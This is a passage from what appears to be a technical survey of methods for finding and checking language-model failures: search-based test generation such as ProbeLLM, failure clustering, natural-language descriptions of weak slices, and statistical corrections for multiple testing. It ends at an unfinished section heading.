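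## Generating new test inputs and grouping the failures they produce

A good slicing function is of little use if the test set contains very few members of the slice. Suppose a developer suspects that a model designs databases badly when a book can have several authors and an author can have several books. If 0.5% of a 1,000-item benchmark requires such a design, the developer has only five items to test. If the model gets three of them wrong, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The developer would need a 20,000-item benchmark to collect 100 such items by slicing.

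The alternative is to write new test items, as CheckList did with templates in 2020. In 2022, AdaTest gave part of the writing to a language model, which proposed sentences similar to ones that had already caused failures. A person then decided which to keep. AutoBencher removed most of the human work. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding et al., 2025) describes it as taking a topic, repeatedly retrieving related pages from a source such as Wikipedia, and turning them into a difficult benchmark.

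### How ProbeLLM searches for failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates both finding failures and grouping them. The method starts with benchmark questions that the tested model got wrong. A second language model, the generator, writes a new question, the tested model answers it, and a judge model compares the answer with a reference answer. The outcome affects which question the generator builds on next.

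ProbeLLM generates new questions in two ways. Broad search, which the paper calls Macro, looks for new areas of weakness. It clusters the questions asked so far, takes the most central question from each cluster, and has the generator write a new question on a topic that none of them covers. Local search, or Micro, checks whether a failure recurs by changing details of one earlier question, such as a name or an attribute, while keeping the topic.

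Each kind of search builds a tree in which every node is a question the model has answered and its children are questions derived from it. ProbeLLM first chooses between the two trees. It then moves down the chosen one, always taking the child with the highest score, until it reaches a question that has room for another child. The score of a question *v* with parent *u* is:

**Score(v) = E(v) / N(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))**

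Here *N* counts how often the search has visited a question, and *E* counts how many of those visits produced a new failure. The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for questions that the search has rarely visited, and β sets its size. (The formula replaces a visit count of 0 with 1.) Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 20 visits:

| Question | Visits | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
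|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The search picks B, even though A has the higher failure rate, because B's failure rate is still uncertain after two visits. If the tested model then answers the new question correctly, B's score drops to 0.84 and the search returns to A.

A search like this needs reliable reference answers, because a wrong one can make a correct answer look like a failure and lead the search to generate more questions of the same kind. ProbeLLM therefore uses only questions with definite answers, and the generator can search the web or run Python code to find those answers. Five annotators checked a sample and, on average, judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They always agreed with the judge model about whether the tested model's answer matched the reference.

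Published benchmarks also contain wrong reference answers, but the 6.4% of references that remain wrong matter more for strong models. If every wrong reference produced an apparent failure, wrong references would account for 8% of the failures of a model with a measured error rate of 80%, and 22% of the failures of GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, which had an error rate of 29%.

### From failures to described clusters

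ProbeLLM has GPT-5.2 describe what went wrong in each answer, joins this description to the question, and embeds the combined text. Embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group failures by topic. It then clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where points are densely packed. HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it labels isolated points as noise rather than assigning them to a cluster.

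A language model then writes a description of each cluster. For larger clusters, ProbeLLM gives it about three failures from the centre and some from the edge, pairing each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model got right. The central failures show what usually goes wrong, and the pairs help to show where the problem stops.

One cluster is about database design. In its example, the model stores the author's name in the table of books despite creating a separate table of authors, so changing the name would require edits in two places. A language model that saw only the failures might describe the cluster as "fails at database design". If it also saw the nearest success, and that were a library in which every book has one author (an invented contrast), it would have reason to write a narrower description.

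The clusters made sense to the annotators. When they saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also gave the descriptions average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

Cluster membership was less stable. Huang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size and another HDBSCAN setting that affects how dense a cluster must be, then looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings. On average, these pairs shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the tested model. The paper describes this as high stability, but at 55%, pairs were apart under almost half the combinations. This percentage also rises when a setting merges many clusters into one, so a high value doesn't guarantee that different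 settings found the same groups.

### What ProbeLLM found

The main experiment covered 12 models, with 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions at a cost of less than $0.10 each, so testing one model cost under $50. For four of the models, Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM's clusters with clusters of the same model's failures on existing benchmarks:

| Model | Error rate on generated questions | ProbeLLM: clusters | ProbeLLM: average size | Benchmarks: clusters | Benchmarks: average size |
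|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 10 | 10.8 | 4 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 11 | 13.6 | 2 | 114.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 18 | 10.6 | 6 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 19 | 12.6 | 4 | 60.3 |

The ProbeLLM paper clustered equal numbers of failures from ProbeLLM and from benchmarks together, and only a small fraction of the clusters contained both. It concludes that ProbeLLM finds many weaknesses that benchmarks miss.

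The number of clusters is weak evidence for this, though the claim is plausible. Local search generates variations on a question that has already led to failures, and the embeddings of these variations tend to be close together. HDBSCAN groups points in dense regions, so some clusters may simply reflect where the search generated many variations. Across the 12 models, the number of clusters also rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.86. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. But every model answered the same number of questions, so weaker models also produced more failures to cluster.

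HDBSCAN labeled 37% of Llama's failures and 51% of Claude's as noise, meaning they did not fit into any cluster. These failures may still be real mistakes, but the search found too few similar ones to suggest a pattern.

On Llama, ProbeLLM's test inputs produced an average error rate of 80%, compared with 50% for AutoDetect, an earlier tool for finding weaknesses, and 41% for PAIR. PAIR looks for prompts that get past a model's safety training, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a strict competitor.

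The ProbeLLM paper does not include experiments that remove the method's components one at a time, so it is hard to say which of them matter. Deeper search found more failures on four of the five benchmarks. The balance between broad and local search had no consistent relationship with the error rate, and the paper interprets this as support for letting the formula choose the balance. Comparing the formula with a fixed split, or with a random choice of which question to build on, would have tested this directly.

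### Searching Wikipedia on a budget

Song and colleagues look for gaps in a model's factual knowledge. Their copy of Wikipedia has 28.8 million paragraphs, and 25 questions on each would come to 720 million. Their method, *stochastic error ascent*, asks about a small fraction of the paragraphs and uses the errors to decide where to look next:

1. It starts with 40 random paragraphs. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one and rewords them, for a total of 25 per paragraph.
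2. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, that paragraph becomes a source.
3. For each source, the method retrieves the 50 most similar paragraphs, comparing article abstracts first to save time. It draws the next 40 paragraphs at random from everything it has retrieved.
4. It drops a source if the paragraphs it led to, directly or indirectly, have an average error rate below 50%.

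Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions and cost between $29 and $77 per model, depending mainly on how much text the model writes before answering. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that the paragraph supported the reference answer every time. This check doesn't show that a question makes sense to someone who can't see the paragraph.

With equal numbers of questions, Song and colleagues' method produced an average error rate of 38% across eight models, compared with 30% for AutoBencher. They also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, which invents tasks without consulting a knowledge base. That ratio means little because it compares the number of failed paragraphs in their method with the number of failed tasks in Automated Capability Discovery.

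The search also seems to find material that is hard for models in general. Song and colleagues tested seven of the models on one another's question sets. Only DeepSeek-V3 had its lowest score on the set built from its own errors, and four of the other models also had their lowest scores on that set. GPT-4o got 60% right on its own set and 56% on DeepSeek-V3's. An evaluator who wants to know what is unusual about a model should therefore test other models on the same questions.

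### Clusters of failures have no error rate

Unlike slices, ProbeLLM's clusters contain only wrong answers and are based partly on how those answers went wrong. The clusters are meant to identify failure modes.

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the input alone cannot explain a failure. One of its examples asks for all solutions of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three (the possible orders of 10, 10 and 1) but gave only one as its final answer. A capability tree would put this question under equations, although the model solved the equation and failed only by leaving two solutions out of its answer.

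ErrorMap has a language model read each wrong answer alongside the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The model lists what a correct answer requires, finds the first major error and gives that error a short label. A language model then sorts the labels into categories, revising the categories as it reads more labels, and can divide each category further.

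ErrorAtlas is the result of applying ErrorMap to 83 models and 35 datasets. To save computation, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all. They obtained 17 main categories. The most common was leaving out a required element (15.6% of the failures), followed by misunderstanding the task (11.5%) and faulty logic (9.1%).

The individual diagnoses are less certain than these percentages make them seem. A second language model accepted 91% of them, but it may have accepted some that were plausible and wrong. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals, 25% were for a different error.

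The percentages are also shares of failures, not error rates. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, point out that catalogues like ErrorAtlas report the probability of a category given that an error has occurred. They don't report how likely the error was in the first place, and a cluster of failures has the same gap. Suppose two clusters each contain 30 failures, and the model's error rate on all other inputs is 5%:

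| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 30 |
| Attempts at this kind of input | 40 | 3,000 |
| Error rate | 75% | 1% |
| Error gap | +70 points | −4 points |
| Excess errors | 28 | −120 |

Cluster A reveals a serious weakness. The model handles the kind of input in Cluster B better than most, and the cluster has 30 failures only because there were so many attempts. Cluster B might still deserve attention if its failures are dangerous.

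The same problem affects comparisons between models. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, reasoning errors made up a larger share of GPT-4o's failures than of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but that doesn't mean GPT-4o made more of them. If one model fails 100 questions and 40% of the failures are reasoning errors, it makes 40 such errors, while a model that fails 200 questions with a share of 30% makes 60. Counts are safer when both models answered the same questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared counts for two versions of Gemini 1.5 and found that Pro made fewer calculation errors than Flash.

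To get an error rate for a cluster of failures, an evaluator has to turn the cluster's description into a slicing criterion that can also include questions the model answered correctly. For example, "omits one of the solutions" can become "asks for all solutions", which a slicing function can apply to every question in the benchmark. The original description won't work as a criterion because no correct answer can meet it. The error rate on the new slice includes every kind of mistake, so to get the rate of omitted solutions, the evaluator divides the number of answers that omit a solution by the size of the slice.

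### Why a search exaggerates failure rates

ProbeLLM keeps the questions that the tested model got right, so an evaluator could calculate an error rate. But that rate would still depend on how many questions of each kind the search generated. Suppose one kind of question makes up 2% of ordinary use, and a model fails on 60% of those questions and 4% of all others. Its error rate in ordinary use is 5.1%. If a search devotes 80% of its questions to that kind, the same model's measured error rate is 48.8%.

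Song and colleagues' experiments show this effect in four models. The cumulative error rate rose over the 20 rounds when their method selected the paragraphs, but barely rose when they chose paragraphs at random from the same copy of Wikipedia. The method succeeded at finding errors, but the higher rate isn't an estimate of the model's error rate across Wikipedia.

The failure rate inside the weak area can also be too high. If the model fails mainly on database designs with many tables, and local search generates more questions similar to the failures, it will produce more of these designs than the description "database design" would suggest.

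The choice of generator also affects the result. Huang and colleagues repeated the search on four benchmarks with two other models writing the questions:

| Tested model | Error rate, questions by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Error rate, questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini appears to be much better than DeepSeek on Claude's questions, but the two perform equally on Llama's. Llama may have written harder questions or supplied more wrong reference answers, and we can't tell which from the error rates alone.

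Failures found by a search may also be a poor guide to a model's ordinary performance. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of failures that ProbeLLM had found and questions the models had answered correctly. Accuracy improved on a set of questions from the search that had high error rates, but stayed about the same on ordinary benchmark questions. They emphasise that the training did no harm, but it also brought no clear benefit outside the kinds of question that the search had selected.

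### Sampling again from a fixed description

An evaluator can get a meaningful failure rate by ending the search and drawing a fresh sample. The description, the generator, its instructions and the number of questions must all be final before sampling starts. The generator's input must not reveal which questions the tested model has failed, and the evaluator has to score every valid question, including those the model gets right. Removing faulty questions is fine if whoever removes them doesn't know how the model did.

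Suppose that 60 questions in a search fit the description "asks for a database in which a book can have several authors and an author can have several books", and the model fails 45 of them, or 75%. The evaluator then generates 200 new questions from the description, and the model fails 70 of them, or 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 42%. The weakness may well be real, but the search overstated it, giving a failure rate more than twice the new estimate.

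The evaluator also needs a comparison set. If the same generator writes 200 questions about other database designs and the model fails 20 of them, the failure rate is 10%, which is 25 points lower than in the first set. Using one generator for both sets makes it less likely that the difference comes from the generator's style or from errors in its reference answers, provided the style and the error rate are similar in both sets.

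This rate depends on how the generator interprets the description. A generator might write about libraries nearly every time, while real users ask about hospitals and shops. Instructions that specify a range of settings can help, but measuring how common each setting is requires real inputs.

Real inputs also show how common the slice is. If a slicing function finds that 50 of 10,000 user requests (0.5%) fit the description, an error rate 25 points higher would mean about 12 more errors on those 50 than on the same number of other database requests. The evaluator can also run the model on the 50 requests. An error rate of 35% predicts 17 or 18 failures, so if the model fails on only 5, the generated questions are probably harder than the ones people ask.

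## Describing a group in words and checking the description

A cluster is only a list of inputs. To predict which new inputs the model will get wrong, someone first has to describe what the inputs in the cluster share, for example "the question involves an exchange rate". This description can serve as a slicing criterion, but it may be false.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of a developer who looks at a group of dash-cam photos and concludes that a self-driving car's model misses stop signs in snow. The company might then collect more photos in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the model actually does just as well in snow, the company has wasted its effort, and retraining on the new photos could make the model worse elsewhere.

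### Writing a description

A good description lets a second person decide whether a new input belongs to the group. Johnson and colleagues told the participants in their study to describe a single concept, without joining two with "or", and to avoid vague words. For example, "tennis rackets designed for children" is better than "small tennis rackets" because people disagree about which rackets are small.

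Prompts for language models contain similar instructions. The prompt in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) asks for a short label and a description of one or two sentences. The description must be specific but leave out names, dates and anything else that applies only to the current example. EvalTree's prompt asks for a phrase that covers every skill in a group and nothing else.

The right amount of detail depends on the purpose. In their ErrorMap prompt, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". The general label makes sense for a catalogue of failure modes, but a slicing criterion has to describe the input, so an evaluator who wants a slice needs the word "anatomical".

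### Proposing descriptions and scoring them

A language model that is given only failures may describe a feature that is just as common among the inputs the tested model got right. TextDiff and D5 reduce this risk by describing how two sets of texts differ. To analyse errors, an evaluator puts the inputs that the tested model got wrong in one set and those it got right in the other.

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextDiff. The method shows GPT-3 five texts from each of two sets and has it complete a sentence about how the second set differs from the first. Some prompts use only texts that a classifier can confidently assign to one set, because these should show the difference most clearly. Thirty prompts with two completions each produce 60 candidate descriptions.

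Ten texts are too few to show that a description is right. If half of all inputs have a property unrelated to the errors, there is a 3.5% chance that it appears in at least four of the five failures and at most one of the five successes. Among 100 such properties that GPT-3 could propose, three or four on average will seem to separate the failures from the successes.

TextDiff has another language model check each candidate description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. The checker answers whether the first text fits the description better than the second, then answers again with the order reversed. The description scores 1 if the answers favour the text from the target set, 0 if they favour the other, and 0.5 if they favour neither. An average of 0.5 means the description does not distinguish the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

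Zhong and colleagues tried this on 54 pairs of text sets that people had already described. With a small version of GPT-3 and no checking, one of the top five descriptions was close to the human one for 7% of the pairs. Checking raised this to 31%, training GPT-3 on examples of the task raised it to 61%, and using a larger version raised it to 76%.

The researchers also ran TextDiff on a collection of text messages, and it produced the description that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether links affected a spam classifier trained on these messages, they gave it ten of their own harmless messages that contained links. The classifier flagged all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but removing the links gives stronger evidence that they affect the classifier than a high score, which shows only that links and spam occur together.

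*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes D5, which adds a goal that the user states, such as understanding why a model fails. The system proposes and checks descriptions on half of the data, and people can check them on the other half. A description's score, called *validity*, is the share of texts in one set that fit it minus the share in the other set. If a description fits 30% of the inputs the model gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, its validity is 0.2. With perfect labels, TextDiff would score the same description at 0.6, which is (1 + validity) / 2.

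Validity and the error gap always have the same sign, but they can differ greatly in size. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and the description above has a validity of 0.2 for both:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total errors | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that fit the description | 30 | 6 |
| Correct answers that fit it | 90 | 98 |
| Error rate inside the slice | 25.0% | 5.8% |
| Error rate outside the slice | 8.0% | 1.6% |
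| Error gap | 17.0 points | 4.2 points |

For an accurate model, a description can therefore have a respectable validity even though the model answers nearly every matching question correctly.

Zhong and colleagues tested D5 on 300 artificial problems. Each problem had one difference that was relevant to the goal, such as topic, and a more obvious one that was irrelevant, such as language. When GPT-4 proposed the descriptions and the goal was stated, D5 found the relevant difference 27% of the time with checking and 8% without it.

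On real data, D5 produced 3,296 descriptions. The researchers chose 21 that looked promising and paid people to check them on the unused half of the data. Thirteen remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing, but this is weak evidence about the other 3,275.

Zhong and colleagues discuss five of the 13 in detail. All five had lower validity when people judged them on the unused half than when a language model judged them on the first half, and for four of them it fell by more than half. One of these four, a description about informal language, came from comparing the errors of two models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its validity fell from 0.24 to 0.08. (The paper is inconsistent about which model does better on informal text.) Validity probably fell partly because the first half had already been used in selecting the descriptions, and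 partly because people and the language model applied them differently.

### How often people's descriptions were correct

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people who look at a discovered slice reach a correct conclusion about the model. They trained an image model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino and four from PlaneSpot, two clustering methods that use the model's errors. They made four more per object by picking misclassified images at random, for a total of 60 slices.

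The 15 participants were students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them, and three people saw each slice. For each slice, they looked at 20 images with the model's errors marked, wrote a description of where the model does badly, and then selected the images that fit their description. This produced 180 descriptions, called hypotheses in the study.

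To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched the text. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that did match. They then compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that matched it. They excluded 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matches.

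| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. Random errors did better than one might expect, perhaps because a random sample of errors contains more of the kinds of input the model often gets wrong.

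*Coherence*, the degree to which the members of a slice fit one description, did not predict whether the description was correct. For slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fit the description had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with correctness. (0 means no consistent relationship, and 1 means that both measures rank the descriptions in the same order.) Of the descriptions that fit at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for these two methods.

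People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three viewers wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they wrote three different descriptions for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could benefit from such disagreement by discussing several candidate descriptions. The team could then test each one.

The percentages of correct descriptions depend heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for the check. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical pictures. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the photographs that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all photographs of broccoli. Johnson and colleagues therefore repeated the check in two other ways:

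| Method of checking | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Compare with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Same, but retrieve photographs that match the description better than the object's name | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The order of the three methods never changed, and Domino was always significantly better than random errors, so these findings are more reliable than any single percentage. However, the significance tests treated the three descriptions of each slice as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The photographs for the check also came from the same pool as the slices, so participants may have already seen some of them.

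The study covers only one model, everyday photographs and student participants. Experts might interpret slices from their own field differently, and the 44 excluded descriptions may concern rarer kinds of image.

### Selecting the errors within a concept

Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices can mislead because the algorithms that find them look for high error rates. An algorithm may select the inputs within a concept that the model got wrong and leave out most of those it got right.

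Suppose 200 questions in a dataset involve an exchange rate, and the model gets 40 of them wrong. Its error rate on all other questions is also 20%, so exchange rates cause it no special difficulty. An error-seeking method returns a slice of 20 of these questions, 15 of which the model got wrong:

| | Questions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the returned slice | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Other exchange-rate questions | 180 | 25 | 13.9% |
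| All exchange-rate questions | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The slice is coherent because every question in it involves an exchange rate. A reader will probably describe it accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion about the model. A significance test on the 20 questions wouldn't prevent this. A random sample of that size would contain about four errors, so the test would correctly show that 15 is too many to be due to chance, but the slice contains that many because the method selected them.

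Alternatively, the slice may reflect a real weakness but have too broad a description. Suppose 25 of the 200 questions require converting through a third currency, and the model gets 18 of those wrong. Its error rate would be 72% on these questions and 12.6% on the other 175, but still 20% across all exchange-rate questions. An evaluator who checked only the broad description might dismiss a serious problem.

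### Checking all matching inputs

The remedy is to apply the description to every input in the dataset, including those the model got right. In the example, a slicing function that labelled the inputs accurately would find all 200 exchange-rate questions, and the apparent 75% error rate would fall to 20%.

The evaluator should include the original 20 questions in this count. Leaving them out gives an error rate of 13.9%, which is too low because the method put a disproportionate number of the errors in those 20. Testing the model on new questions avoids this bias. If the evaluator collects 200 new exchange-rate questions of the same kind, the model should get about 40 wrong.

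Correct answers can also help to narrow the description, as with ProbeLLM's pairs of failures and successes. In the second version of the example, most of the questions the model answers correctly require only one conversion. Failures that don't fit the description can show that it is too narrow. If the model makes similar mistakes when it has to convert miles to metres and then to feet, the problem may be successive conversions in general, not just of currencies.

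Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools for checking a description retrieve examples similar to those it was based on. They propose retrieving *counter-evidence*, examples that contradict the description, because people tend to look for confirmation. Several of their participants said they wanted to see more than the 20 images in the slice.

### Evidence from text

No one seems to have run an equivalent of Johnson and colleagues' experiment on text, with either people or language models writing the descriptions, though two studies test parts of the process.

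Zeng and colleagues came closest to validating descriptions when they tested them on unseen questions. A language model decided which of the new questions each description covered, and the researchers calculated the tested model's accuracy on all the covered questions, including those it answered correctly. EvalTree did best, even though TextDiff had the unfair advantage of selecting its descriptions with the labelling procedure later used to assess them. But the comparison used average accuracy, which doesn't reveal how many individual descriptions were wrong, and the researchers didn't compare the results with descriptions of random errors. Adding that comparison would take little extra work and could greatly change how impressive a method looks, since 35% of the descriptions based on random errors were correct in the image study.

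*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find and describe a model's known weaknesses, using mathematics and health questions already labelled by subject or skill. A label counted as a known weakness if the tested model got at least a third of the questions with that label wrong. Another language model then rated how well the descriptions matched each known weakness, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

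The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and ask what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5 across seven combinations of model and dataset, and it beat an adapted version of D5 in six of them. IntegrAI clusters the questions and revises each cluster's description using similar questions from outside the cluster. It scored between 2.4 and 3.1.

These results don't show that comparing failures with successes is unhelpful. The rating uses only the best match for each known weakness, so adding false descriptions doesn't lower a method's score. The simple method scored highest on a set of mathematics questions in which all five subjects counted as weaknesses, so just listing the subjects in the data would have scored well.

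Stringham and colleagues also tested whether people could use descriptions to anticipate GPT-3.5's mistakes. Twenty people judged whether they would rely on the model for each question in a set, read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved, but no control group repeated the task without reading the descriptions.

The effect varied widely by subject. Participants' accuracy at predicting the model's mistakes rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think that participants sometimes applied a description to questions it didn't clearly cover. An accurate description can therefore still mislead people who can't tell which inputs it applies to.

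## Testing whether an error gap could be chance

A slice can show an error gap by chance, even if its description is accurate and the model is no more likely to fail on its inputs than on the rest. A benchmark contains only some of the possible questions, and different questions would give slightly different error rates.

### One slice chosen in advance

Suppose an evaluator names a single slice before looking at any results. The model gets 20 of its 50 inputs wrong (40%) and 190 of the other 950 (20%), an error gap of 20 points. The *standard error* measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample of inputs to another:

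**Standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ )**

Here *p₁* and *n₁* are the error rate and number of inputs inside the slice, and *p₀* and *n₀* are those outside it. In the example, the standard error is √(0.24/50 + 0.16/950) = 0.070, or 7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval, which in the example is 20 points plus or minus about 14. If the evaluator repeated the test on many new samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

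Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 inputs in the slice. Using ten times as many inputs outside the slice would leave the margin at about 14 points, while doubling the slice to 100 inputs would reduce it to 10.

This formula relies on a normal (bell-curve) approximation that is poor for small slices. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. If a model makes no errors on a slice of ten inputs, the formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from 0% to 28%. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which extend easily to gaps because the evaluator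 can draw many plausible error rates for each group and subtract one group's from the other's.

### Searching many slices

The interval above assumes that the evaluator chose the slice in advance. Suppose instead that a search covers 40 separate slices of 25 inputs, and the model's true error rate is 20% in every one. Each slice has a 1.7% chance of showing an error rate of 40% or more. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is 1 − 0.983⁴⁰, or about half.

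An evaluator who then calculated a confidence interval for that slice alone would get a gap of about 21 points, plus or minus 19. The interval excludes zero even though nothing is wrong with the slice. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the general formula for independent slices. If each test has a false-alarm rate of α, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* tests is 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ. With α at 5% and 40 tests, the chance is 87%.

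Testing only the most striking slice after looking at the results has the same effect, because the evaluator has already informally compared all the slices. *meval* (2025), a toolkit for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, calls this "hypothesizing after the results are known".

The problem is severe when language models do the searching. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The searching models reported the patterns they judged to be present, without a statistical test. The researchers tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the search method. Not all of these patterns were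 failures, but a search for weak slices could produce false findings in the same way.

### What each correction controls

A *permutation test* estimates how large a gap chance alone can produce. The evaluator keeps the model's results and the slice size fixed, assigns the "in" labels to inputs at random, records the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. In the first example, a gap of at least 20 points in either direction appears in about 0.14% of these shuffles, and this fraction is the *p-value*. The test needs no normal approximation, so it also works for small slices.

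The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each p-value has to be below 5%/40 = 0.125%, so the slice with a p-value of 0.14% would narrowly fail. Holm's method, which *meval* uses, is slightly less strict. Both keep the chance of at least one false alarm at or below 5%, but they miss more real gaps than uncorrected tests do.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported slices that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is the permitted rate multiplied by the rank and divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that slice and every slice ranked above it. Suppose the permitted rate is 10% and these are the five smallest of 40 p-values:

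| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.25% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.40% | 0.50% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.90% | 0.75% | No |
| 4 | 0.95% | 1.00% | Yes |
| 5 | 3.00% | 1.25% | No |

If none of the remaining 35 slices is within its limit, the procedure reports the first four, including the third. The Bonferroni correction would report only the first. The more lenient procedure makes sense when the evaluator can tolerate a few false leads, for instance because someone will examine every reported slice.

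Both corrections have to include every slice the evaluator tested. If someone entered only the five p-values above, the limits would rise to between 2% and 10%, and all five slices would pass. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across all comparisons for this reason.

The standard guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg also requires the tests to be independent or to have certain kinds of positive dependence, but slices often overlap in complicated ways. *SubROC* (2025), a tool that searches for subgroups, uses the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any dependence. With 40 tests, its limits are about 4.3 times stricter, and none of the slices in the table would pass.

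The *maximum-statistic test* accounts for overlap between slices. In each shuffle, the evaluator reassigns the errors among the inputs once, recalculates the gap for every slice and records only the largest. A slice passes if its real gap is larger than this maximum in at least 95% of the shuffles. In the search over 40 slices, about half the shuffles would contain a slice with an error rate of 40%, so a real slice at 40% would fall far short of the 95% threshold. It would need about 12 or 13 errors in 25 inputs to pass. If two slices share most of their inputs, their gaps rise and fall together, so including both barely raises the gap needed to pass.

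If no slice has a real gap, this test has at most a 5% chance of reporting any. If some slices do have real gaps, keeping that 5% limit for the others requires further assumptions.

Small slices produce the largest gaps by chance, so they can set an unreasonably high threshold for large slices. Dividing each gap by its standard error reduces this problem. Selecting by p-value tends to favour larger slices instead. *FreaAI* (2021), an earlier slice-finding tool, notes this tendency in its own p-value filter and describes it as an advantage, since small slices are more likely to be artefacts.

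EvalTree doesn't correct for multiple tests, so it could report many false weaknesses. By default, Zeng and colleagues allow it to report nodes with as few as five questions. Suppose the accuracy threshold is 50% and the model's true accuracy is 50% everywhere. The model will get all five questions wrong in about 3% of five-question nodes, and each of those nodes will pass a test at the 5% level. If the search reached 300 five-question nodes, it would report about nine false weaknesses. Lowering the threshold to 40% would exclude these nodes, but it would also exclude a large node where the model's true accuracy is 42%.

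### Checking the survivors on new inputs

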